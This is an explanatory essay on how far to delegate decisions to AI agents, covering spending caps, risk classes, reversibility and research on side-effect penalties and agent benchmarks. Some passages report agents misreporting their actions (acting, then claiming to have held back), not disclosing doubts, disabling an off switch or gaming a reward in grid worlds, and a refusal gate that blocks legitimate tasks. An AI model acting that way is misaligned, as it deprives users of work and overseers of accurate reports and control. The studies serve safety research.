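A cap can make things worse if harm rises as the capped number falls. For example, if a parent sets a tight price limit on an agent that buys a child's car seat, and every certified seat costs more than the limit, the agent may stay within budget by buying a more dangerous, uncertified seat. Restricting the agent to a list of certified models would address the safety concern, and the parent could then add a price limit.

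### When nobody knows how needs vary

Whether a cap is the best limit also depends on how likely each right amount is. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the delegate wants to spend 0.1 more than the right amount, which is either 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. Suppose the principal allows only those two amounts. In the low case the delegate would like to spend 0.5, but it picks 0.4 because 0.9 is much further away. It also picks correctly in the high case, so the loss is zero. The best cap, 0.9, lets the delegate spend 0.5 in the low case, which gives an expected loss of 0.005.

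The condition f + b f′ fails when the right amounts bunch together and then become rare, as they often do in shopping. If the two suitable laptops cost $400 and $900, a user should approve those two models instead of setting a limit of $900.

A principal who has just started using an agent may have no idea how often it will need $50 and how often $800. Two papers from 2026 study which rule performs best in the worst case when this distribution is unknown.

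Jia assumes that the principal knows only the average of what the delegate will want. The best rule is then a random cap. The principal draws a cap at random, tells the delegate what it is, and lets the delegate choose freely below it. With a bias of 0.25 and an average of 0.5, half of the draws give a cap of 0.75, and the rest give caps between 0.25 and 0.75. Randomness helps because every fixed cap performs especially badly under some pattern of needs, but no single pattern is that bad for all the caps in the lottery.

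He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, assume that the principal doesn't even know the average. Fixed caps then have no advantage, because for any bias b up to 1/2, no fixed delegation set guarantees a loss below b², the loss from setting no limit. Any set that lets the delegate respond to circumstances contains some action that the delegate will take when it is too high by the full b, and that may be the worst case.

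Their best rule always allows a low default amount and always forbids the amounts just above it. Beyond this gap, it usually allows a range of higher amounts with a random floor and ceiling. The delegate leaves the default only when the need is large enough to make the jump worthwhile. They compare this to a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer but allows a much higher one for an exceptional candidate.

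Whether a lottery is worth building into a payment system depends on how much it gains. With a bias of 0.25, Jia's random cap lowers the worst-case loss from 0.0625 to about 0.0540, and the rule from He and colleagues, which assumes less knowledge, lowers it to about 0.0594. With a bias of 0.1, Jia's cap reduces the loss by less than 1%, and the other rule reduces it by about 0.01%. Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. Software could run one easily, but a user whose agent could spend $750 on Monday and $300 on Tuesday would want a better reason than ease. For a mildly biased agent, a fixed cap is nearly as good as a random one, and according to He and colleagues' result, so is no cap at all.

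That last conclusion holds only because the delegates in these models never want more than b above the right amount. A criminal who takes over an agent wants everything on the card. The right cap against theft depends on what the user can afford to lose, so it may differ from the one that best corrects a bias. Setting the lower of the two caps covers both risks, but it also blocks more purchases that would have been right.

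### Which AI agents fit the model

When the assumptions hold, a cap is a principled boundary as well as an operational limit. The number is based on how biased the delegate is and how needs vary, and software can enforce it without judgement. An arbitrary cap of $500 has no such basis.

A cap best suits an agent that repeatedly makes one kind of purchase, such as restocking a known item, renting computing power or buying advertising space. The decision is close to a single number, and wasting $2,000 is worse than wasting $200. Agents also fit two of the theory's background assumptions fairly well, because their users can't pay or fine them and the software holds to the cap. Companies that train agents can also try to reduce the bias itself, which Holmström's principal could not do.

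The direction of the bias is harder to establish. If an agent's maker takes a commission on sales, it is reasonable to guess that the agent overspends. Otherwise the user has to measure the bias, since the theory gives no value of b for any AI agent. One way to do this is to sample the agent's past purchases and compare each price with what the user would have paid. Suppose the right amounts were spread fairly evenly up to $300 and the agent overspent by about $30 each time. The bias is then 0.1, and the best cap is $270. If the agent overspent by $90 on some purchases and underspent by $30 on others, its bias isn't constant and the formula doesn't apply. A model update could also change the bias, so the user would have to take a new sample.

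A user who finds that the agent is more biased in some categories than in others should set different caps for them. In Jain and Roy's model, the principal lowers the cap as the expected conflict rises and removes all discretion once it passes 1/2. So a principal who can set caps gains most from learning that the conflict is large. For example, a user who learns that an agent's maker has signed a deal with an electronics chain has good reason to lower the electronics cap and leave the grocery cap unchanged.

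Whether the agent has the information it needs depends on which fact matters. A travel agent of this sort may have every fare on the route but not the weekend the family meant. Muse could read the buyer's messages, but only Robb knew he was out.

Caps are least suited to agents that send messages, share data or delete files, because the harm depends much more on which message or file is involved than on how many. An agent limited to ten deletions a day can still delete the only copy of a wedding video on its first. A cap on messages per hour or files per day does, however, contain an agent that has gone badly wrong.

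## How can decisions be sorted by how much harm they could do?

Software that caps deletions counts a wedding video the same as a blurry duplicate. A principal who cares about the difference has to sort decisions by how much harm they could do, and give the agent more freedom where less harm is possible.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation to businesses, sorted decisions by potential harm when it put an agent in charge of its own IT support desk. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, were rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent resolves these without an engineer,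 and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

These tiers are risk classes. The type of ticket determines how far the agent is trusted, so nobody at Dayos has to decide this each time a ticket arrives.

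### What to sort

Dayos sorted tasks, which may take several steps. An organisation can also sort single actions, such as deleting a file, uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, or whole systems. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, for example, places each of its agents on one of five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, while those at the top may need technical checks that enforce policy while the agents run.

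A large unit of classification saves work because MSD can classify an agent just once. But that class then covers everything the agent does, from trivial actions to dangerous ones. Classifying single actions is more precise, but it takes longer and can miss harm that arises only when several actions combine.

### Properties that change who should decide

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter in delegating it. Some, like cost and duration, mostly affect whether delegating is worthwhile. The ones that most affect who should decide are reversibility, criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and subjectivity.

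Criticality is the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to undo. In health care or critical infrastructure, they would give an agent access only when it needs it and only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. This is partly for security, because an outsider can trick an agent into misusing its valid credentials.

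Uncertainty about the situation, the inputs or the chance of success affects when a human should step in. If a hospital's agent reorders the same surgical gloves every month, the hospital can fix the checkpoints in advance. If the manufacturer discontinues the gloves and the agent has to find a substitute, nobody knows beforehand which step will cause trouble, so the agent has to notice problems as they arise and escalate them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, which makes escalation least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it is most needed.

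Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so a person who delegates one has to trust only the checker, not the agent. Open-ended research has no such check, so it needs either a delegate with a strong record or labor-intensive oversight. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose dividing a task until each piece has an output that someone can verify. An agent's market report, for example, might be split into sales figures, which software can compare with the database, and an interpretation, which a person has to read. The check also has to come before the harm, because confirming that an agent has deleted the wrong database does not restore it.

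Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference instead of fact. The paper's example is designing a compelling logo, which typically needs a human to say what they want and respond to drafts. A bad logo does little harm, so subjectivity is a reason to involve a human even when little is at stake. In the economic theory, delegation is worthwhile because the delegate knows the right answer and the principal doesn't, but in matters of taste the principal is the one who knows. The agent also needs to ask the right person, since an on-call engineer can approve a database repair but can't choose somebody else's kitchen tiles.

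These properties can conflict. A payroll run is critical but also predictable and easy to check, so an agent could reasonably prepare it for a human to release. Tomašev and colleagues give no formula for weighing the properties against each other. They want some checks to be compulsory for whole classes of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data, because agents that compete on price or speed would otherwise have a reason to skip them. This is a good argument for fixed classes, since a seller who weighs costs and benefits case by case will tend to decide that an expensive check is unnecessary.

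### Sorting by field of use

Legislators can't examine every action an agent might take, so they tend to sort by what people use AI for. The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant for a listed use in one of eight fields, which INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each entry is fairly specific. Under essential services, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that dispatch ambulances or prioritise emergency patients.

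RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that a system can also be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), published for comment, gives providers examples.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces: nobody may act on a match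 until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

Outside that one use, Article 14 requires only that a person be able to intervene, so a human doesn't have to approve each decision. A high-risk label therefore doesn't stop an AI system from making decisions, though Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts some fully automated decisions about people.

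The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

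Singapore has taken a looser approach. Its framework, announced in January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Each organisation estimates how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, rather than relying on a fixed list of high-risk fields. Factors include the field, whether the agent can change data or only read it, how much freedom it has to plan its own steps, and whether it reads material from untrusted sources. IMDA then recommends human approval for particular actions, including irreversible ones and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

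So under Singapore's framework, a hospital first assesses what an agent is used for and then assesses its actions. Two hospitals could reach different answers about the same agent, which is less likely with the EU's list. But a hospital using the framework can also assess an agent that legislators didn't anticipate.

### Sorting by action

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, write for the engineers who specify what software must do. They begin by asking whether a job needs an agent at all. A job is a strong candidate if it meets most of these criteria:

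- Nobody can lay out the steps in advance.
- The information is unstructured, like clinical notes.
- The work involves acting on other systems.
- Someone can tell whether the agent is making progress.
- The team can limit the harm.
- The team has committed to a measurable advantage over simpler software.

An agent is the wrong choice, however many of these criteria it meets, if a fixed workflow already does the job well enough, if nobody can verify the outcome, if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if the team wants several agents only because the design looks neater.

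The paper applies this test to two imagined systems. An agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes, provided it reduces delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients' stays. An agent that comments on programmers' code fails, even though it poses no direct danger, because the work is predictable enough for a simpler tool.

The team then sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The discharge agent may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to a patient or modify a standing medication order, even if someone tells it to. A hospital agent can seemingly be allowed under the rule against high-stakes actions because the team has barred it from the most dangerous ones.

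Two senior practitioners advised on the criteria and the tiers, but Arora and colleagues have not yet tested them on working systems, so nobody knows whether a hospital that used them would have fewer accidents.

### An appointment and a dose

Suppose a hospital agent can reschedule outpatient appointments and change patients' medicine doses. The harm rating for each task depends on whether tasks are sorted by field or by action.

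Under the AI Act, software that sets doses would probably count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would make the agent high-risk. Its scheduling would probably be classed as high-risk too. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidelines, part of an agentic system is exempt only if it is separable, purely procedural or preparatory, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A scheduler that plans visits around each patient's treatment would be unlikely to meet those conditions. The hospital would then need effective human oversight of both dosing and scheduling, and Article 14 would allow the agent to do both with that oversight in place.

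Under the tiers proposed by Arora and colleagues, the agent could never change a standing dose, however good the oversight. They don't assign a tier to rescheduling, but a hospital might well let the agent move an eye test by itself. So the law adds duties to rescheduling, which is harmless, but would permit a supervised agent to make the dangerous dose change that Arora and colleagues forbid.

If the vendor splits the agent into two products, the dosing software is still high-risk, but the scheduler probably isn't, as long as it doesn't rank emergency patients or decide who is eligible for care. A small difference in function can change the classification. In examples from the European Commission, a public authority's system that invites people to health screenings is high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible, but can fall outside that entry if it only identifies who needs preventive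 care.

The scheduler can still hurt a patient without opening the medication record. If it delays a weekly chemotherapy infusion by seven days, the patient misses a week's treatment. A list of permitted actions might not prevent this either, because the same command is used to reschedule an infusion or an eye test. The hospital would have to classify appointments by what they are for.

Harm can also come from a combination of actions. Suppose the original agent raises a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and then moves the follow-up blood test to next month because the clinic is full. Each step might be defensible on its own, but doctors would have learned from the test that the new dose was too high. Arora and colleagues recommend that the team forbid conflicting combinations of tools and require a check before later steps that change anything. Here, the software could hold any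 change to a blood test if the patient's dose had changed recently.

For a hospital deciding what its agent may do alone, sorting by action is more useful than sorting by legal class, provided the sorting is based on how each action affects the patient. The legal class mainly places duties on a manufacturer before anyone knows which hospitals will buy the product. The lack of a high-risk label is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely act alone.

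### When the average misleads

The expected loss from a decision is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. An agent that wastes $10 on every tenth purchase and one that loses $100,000 on one purchase in 100,000 both have an expected loss of $1 per purchase. A household could absorb the first agent's losses for years, but it might lose its home after a single loss by the second.

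Repetition makes this worse. Suppose a firm's trading agent usually earns 1% on the firm's capital with each trade, but each trade has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything. On average, each trade multiplies the firm's capital by 0.999 × 1.01, or about 1.009. After 1,000 trades, the firm's expected capital is about 7,700 times what it started with, but the chance that it has any capital left is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The average is so high because a firm that survives ends up with about 21,000 times its starting capital. In the other 63% of cases, the firm is bankrupt and has no capital left to trade with.

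This is why a risk class depends on the worst plausible outcome instead of the average one. The outcome has to be plausible because almost any action could end in disaster through some chain of accidents. If a hospital classified decisions by the worst outcome it could imagine, its agent couldn't send an appointment reminder. A risk class therefore has to account for probability too, and the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

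Dayos left likelihood out of its three questions. That is defensible for a new agent, because a company can work out what a bad security change would do long before it can estimate how often the agent would make one. Expected loss is still useful within a class, for example when deciding how many password resets to audit.

### The same mistake, thousands of times

People who make the same kind of decision tend to make different mistakes, but copies of one AI model may all make the same one, which changes the worst outcome even if the average outcome stays the same.

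Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each check one prescription a day, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, the copies will make about 10 a day and very rarely more than 20. If the copies share a flaw and all meet the situation that triggers it on the same day, the average is still 10 a day, but they will make no errors on 999 days out of 1,000 and 10,000 errors on the remaining day.

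Most real cases fall somewhere between. For N copies with an error probability of p, where the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total number of errors is

N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The typical deviation from the average is the square root of the variance. It is about 3 errors with no correlation and about 316 with perfect correlation. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 32, because a slight shared tendency adds up across 10,000 copies.

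Tomašev and colleagues call the underlying problem "cognitive monoculture", where many agents depend on a few models or safety-training recipes. They worry that this creates a single point of failure. The harm can also grow faster than the number of errors. If one hospital's agent orders ten times as much of a drug as it needs, the supplier can probably cope, but if every hospital's agent does so in the same week, the drug runs out.

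A hospital that runs one copy can't see this risk and may reasonably class the decision as moderate. The company that supplies the model knows roughly how many copies are in use, so it can better classify the decision by total harm.

One advantage of shared errors is that engineers can fix them everywhere at once, whereas ten scattered errors might go unnoticed for years. But someone has to notice the error before most of the copies have acted, and IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for oversight to catch a problem in time. Its advice to introduce agents gradually helps. In the prescription example, if an update goes to 100 copies first, a shared flaw causes at most 100 errors on the first day, and the supplier has a chance to stop the rollout. Having a second model check the first also helps, but only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

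### Coarse classes and convenient labels

A fair objection is that classes like these are crude. Dayos treats password resets as harmless, and most of them are. But an impostor asking to reset someone else's password looks much like an employee who has forgotten their own. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it, a step that wouldn't stop an impostor. An auditor might find the mistake two weeks later, if that ticket is in the sample, and Dayos could reset the password again, but the impostor could have read everything in the account by then.

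Sorting decisions into classes also tempts people to choose a convenient label. In Dayos's scheme, the agent handles access requests without an engineer but may not modify permissions, and a busy team could describe the same change either way. The AI Act gives vendors a similar opportunity. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts with the purpose that the provider specifies. Freshfields notes that providers can also declare a system on the high-risk list exempt, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The vendor of a dosing agent might therefore be tempted to call it a documentation assistant.

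The best protection against relabelling is to define a class by its effects. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* explains that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class with a disclaimer or a narrow description if people will realistically use the system for high-risk purposes. Similarly, for products, the European Union's July amendment stops treating AI used only for convenience or efficiency as a safety component, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Dayos could hold back any ticket that lets someone open data they couldn't open before, whatever the ticket is called.

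Crude classes are harder to avoid, because the alternative is for the agent or a person in a hurry to judge every case on its merits. An agent that mistakes an impostor for an employee will also misjudge how dangerous the request is. People can set classes in advance, when they have time to think and colleagues can challenge them. They can also limit exceptions to those that give people more control. If a password request arrives at 3 a.m. from a country where the company has no staff, the agent should be able to pass it to an engineer, but no argument should let it take over a security change. Engineers would still make some trivial security changes by hand, but this adds little work while the tickets the agent can't touch are only a tenth of the total.

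## Why does it matter whether an action can be undone?

An agent has more reason to check before acting when a mistake would be permanent, such as letting an impostor read an employee's account, even if acting looks worth the risk. Economists studying wild land worked out how much more reason in the 1970s.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can build on a tract of wilderness now or wait a few years, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land. If it waits, it can still build later, but if it builds now and the land turns out to be precious, it can't bring the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, argued that keeping the choice open has a value that a plain sum of expected costs and benefits omits. Economists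 call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The option value of waiting exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn more before acting. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, so even someone who cares only about the average result should sometimes postpone a project with a positive expected value.

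Suppose a company's AI agent finds a database that looks abandoned and must decide whether to delete it. There is a 70% chance that deleting it saves $1,000 in storage fees, and a 30% chance that a team still uses it and the company loses $2,000. Deleting is therefore worth 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $2,000 = $100 on average, while leaving the database alone is worth $0, so expected value alone favours deleting.

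The calculation leaves out the option of asking the engineer who built the database and knows whether anyone uses it. The delay from asking her reduces the value by 1. The agent then deletes the database only if nobody uses it, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

If the company has a backup, it can restore data deleted by mistake, which limits the total loss to 2, including any harm to the team in the meantime. Deleting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, slightly more than asking.

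| Choice | Nobody uses the database (0.7) | A team uses it (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once, no backup | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Ask first | +9 | −1 | 6 |
| Delete at once, restore if wrong | +10 | −2 | 6.4 |

The backup changes the best choice, even though the odds, the saving and the importance of the data stay the same. Asking costs 1. It prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 if the deletion is permanent, but only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if the company can restore the data, so the agent should ask only in the first case. It should ask whenever undoing the deletion would cost more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. More generally, if acting is worthwhile at all, an agent should ask first whenever the probability of a mistake times its total cost exceeds the cost of asking.

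In the version without a backup, waiting would be worth 7 if the answer were free. It would be worth only 1 to someone who expected to learn nothing, because they would face the same gamble later. The quasi-option value is the difference, 6.

These figures assume that the backup works. If it fails, the company loses 20, so deleting at once beats asking only if the restoration succeeds at least 93% of the time. A company that has never tested its backups has little reason to assume a rate that high. The figures also assume that the engineer knows the answer and thinks about the request. If she approves every request without looking, asking is worth 1 − 1 = 0.

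The choice here is also all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a decision-maker can choose any level of development in between. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* shows that uncertainty doesn't affect when a firm makes an investment it can fully reverse. So if restoring the database cost nothing, the agent would have no reason to wait.

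### What an undo button leaves out

The "total cost of 2" depends on how completely someone can restore things, how long they have, what it costs, who can do it, and whether anyone notices in time.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for complete restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the principal must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log might meet the first condition but not the other two.

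An action can become harder to undo over time because other people build on its results. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and the experimenters restored the saved original. In every version of the test, this erased the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's paragraph. When both had changed the same line, that method left the file as it was, so a person would have to resolve the conflict. Restoring the database might therefore cost the company in the example 2 on Monday but far more on Friday, after other people have entered a week's orders.

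Whether an action can be undone can also depend on small technical details. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. The tested versions of Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a simple text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered it from a richer editor. Labeling "close tab" as reversible would therefore be correct for only some users.

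The table applies the five parts to actions that agents already take. The entries describe typical cases, and details vary by provider and country.

| Action | How much someone can restore | For how long | At what cost | Who has to act | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | All of it before delivery, nothing once someone has read it | Seconds, if the mail service delays sending | Nothing at first, later an apology | The sender | Often the recipient first |
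| Deleted database | Everything up to the last backup | Until the backup expires | Staff time and recent work | Whoever controls the backups | Anyone whose software stops working |
| Card payment | Usually the money | Weeks or months | Paperwork and a wait | The seller or the card issuer | A cardholder who reads the statement |
| Settled bank transfer | The money, if the recipient still has it | Until the recipient moves it | Possibly a lawsuit | The recipient or a court | An account holder who checks the balance |
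| Disclosed address | Nothing | No time at all | Moving house would limit the harm | Nobody | Perhaps nobody until a stranger arrives |

A $500 card payment and a $500 transfer count the same under a spending cap, but the card payment is easier to undo because the buyer can dispute it through the card company even if the seller refuses to cooperate. A principal can therefore make some actions more reversible in advance, for example by having the agent pay by card instead of by transfer, hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, or move files to a bin that empties after a month. Each of these makes a mistake less harmful, perhaps enough that the agent no longer needs to ask. Nothing similar works for Robb's address, so the check has to happen before the message is sent.

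The last column is easy to overlook. A cardholder who never reads the statement won't use the right to dispute a charge. An agent can help by reporting what it has done, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that many agents don't. They gave 13 agents tasks in which a search showed one matching record but reported a count of two. When they added a tool that could restore whatever the agent changed, agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who doesn't know that a second reservation exists has no reason to ask the agent to restore the first.

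### Early attempts to measure it

Before language models could use tools, researchers tried to give agents a general way to avoid permanent damage. These agents learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. If the designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room, the robot may break a vase in its way. The researchers wanted a penalty that would protect the vase without the designer having to list it.

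An early idea was to make sure the agent could return to where it started. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes a method that trained a second set of behaviours to reset the environment after each attempt, and treated a step as irreversible if the reset became too hard. But this test doesn't measure how much damage the agent does. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back to the start, so the test gives the same result if it breaks a hundred more.

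Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to count how many possible futures an action closes off. Let R(x → y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if the trip takes time. Let c be the current state and b a baseline state, meaning how the world would otherwise have been. The relative reachability penalty is

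d = average over all states y of max(0, R(b → y) − R(c → y)),

and the agent maximises its task reward minus β × d, where the designer chooses β. Suppose a small world has ten states. If pushing a box into a corner puts four of them out of reach, ignoring travel time, the penalty is 0.4. If pushing it sideways puts one out of reach, the penalty is 0.1. The agent then has a reason to push the box sideways, and it did so in the researchers' tests. The older measure gave both moves the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box in the corner.

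Two choices of baseline made agents behave badly. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another test, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When it compared the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing the effect of each action with the effect of doing nothing at that step avoids both problems.

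That stepwise baseline came from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, which introduced attainable utility preservation. Instead of asking which states the agent can still reach, this method asks how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

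Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|,

scaled and then subtracted from the task reward. The other goals can be random. Breaking a machine makes it harder to achieve almost anything that involves the machine, so even random goals tend to register the damage, and in one test five of them were enough. The method also penalises gains in ability. Otherwise an agent could disable its own off switch without penalty, since an agent that stays on can achieve more.

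Turner and colleagues tested both methods in five small grid worlds. An agent that used attainable utility and could plan ahead passed all five. An agent that used relative reachability failed two, disabling the off switch in one and putting the vase back on the belt in the other. They attributed these failures to the method's baseline and to its not counting gains, rather than to the idea of reachability, and expected a version without those features to pass.

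### Why the measures were hard to scale

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a world with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't compute it exactly for anything more complex than a grid world. They also needed a simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Attainable utility needs fewer calculations. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had found that ordinary trained agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects. With the attainable utility penalty, side effects fell to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the usual level on four tasks. The agent also earned less reward on the task with the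 63% figure. Side effects tended to increase as the researchers trained the agent on more varied levels, and the agent stopped moving when they raised the penalty far enough.

Another approach was to learn reversibility from experience. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model in 2021 to judge whether a change is more likely to happen in one direction than in the other. For example, a broken egg never becomes whole again, while an open door can be closed. *When to Ask for Help* used a similar classifier to decide when a robot should call for a human, with irreversibility as the trigger. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a fixed distance ahead, which can make it miss a long route back, and for using a single threshold that designers have to readjust for each environment.

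An office agent would be a harder case than any of these. Nobody can list the states of a company's email, accounts and customers, let alone simulate them. Some of the agent's most important effects would be on what people know, and a simulation of a mail server would leave those out.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a person annotate each tool in a simulated customer service system to record which tools can undo which. A step with an exact inverse can score up to 1, a step that someone can partly compensate for scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. A plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses any plan that scores below 0.80.

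This gate improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work. It helped four of the six models on airline tasks, but on retail tasks it cut one model's score from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the gate may have stopped some serious mistakes. But irreversibility is a better reason to escalate than to refuse, because customers sometimes want an irreversible step, such as cancelling an order, and an agent that refuses it fails them. In the database example, refusing to delete is worth 0, which is less than deleting blindly and much less than asking.

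### Whether current agents recognise a permanent step

A principal could skip the annotations if agents reliably recognised irreversible steps themselves. Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models recognise these steps when there is a visible sign of danger, but often miss them when there isn't.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single detail, and the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

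The models were no more careful when acting would have altered records or sent something. They declined in 63% of those cases, compared with 62% of cases where the user wanted only information. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the tests that called for restraint, the agent acted and then told the user that it had held back. These false reports were rare, but they remove the user's best chance to undo the action in time.

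Those models are a generation behind the ones that Zhao and colleagues tested in October. In their main test, a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a name that two customers share, and the agent can't undo the cancellation. What the search result shows makes a large difference:

| What the search shows | 36 earlier agents cancel | Three newest Claude and GPT models cancel |
|---|---|---|
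| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

When the count was two, the newest models looked up the second reservation every time and then stopped, while the earlier agents often saw the count and cancelled anyway. This improvement doesn't carry over to the last row. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up distinguishes one matching record from two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. A more capable model can't get around this. It could ask every time, but then it would also bother the many users who have only one reservation. The newest models did roughly that when the search always included a note that other records might match, and they rarely acted even when there was only one record.

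The remedy is to change the search. In a simulated shop, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a lookup that also checked the street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

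Users can help by stating their assumptions. When the user only asked for a deletion and the record showed that the folder still held a file, 27 of the earlier agents went ahead with the deletion in 67% of runs. When the user also said that the folder was empty, the rate fell to 28%, because the agents could check that claim against the record.

Even gathering information can close off an option. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time to make one change. Once it reads that something happened, it can no longer change it. In one story, the agent must go back and load a dragon costume onto a van, but a photo may show that the costume stayed behind. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. Across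 30 such stories, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record 4% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 39% for GPT-6 Luna and 56% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

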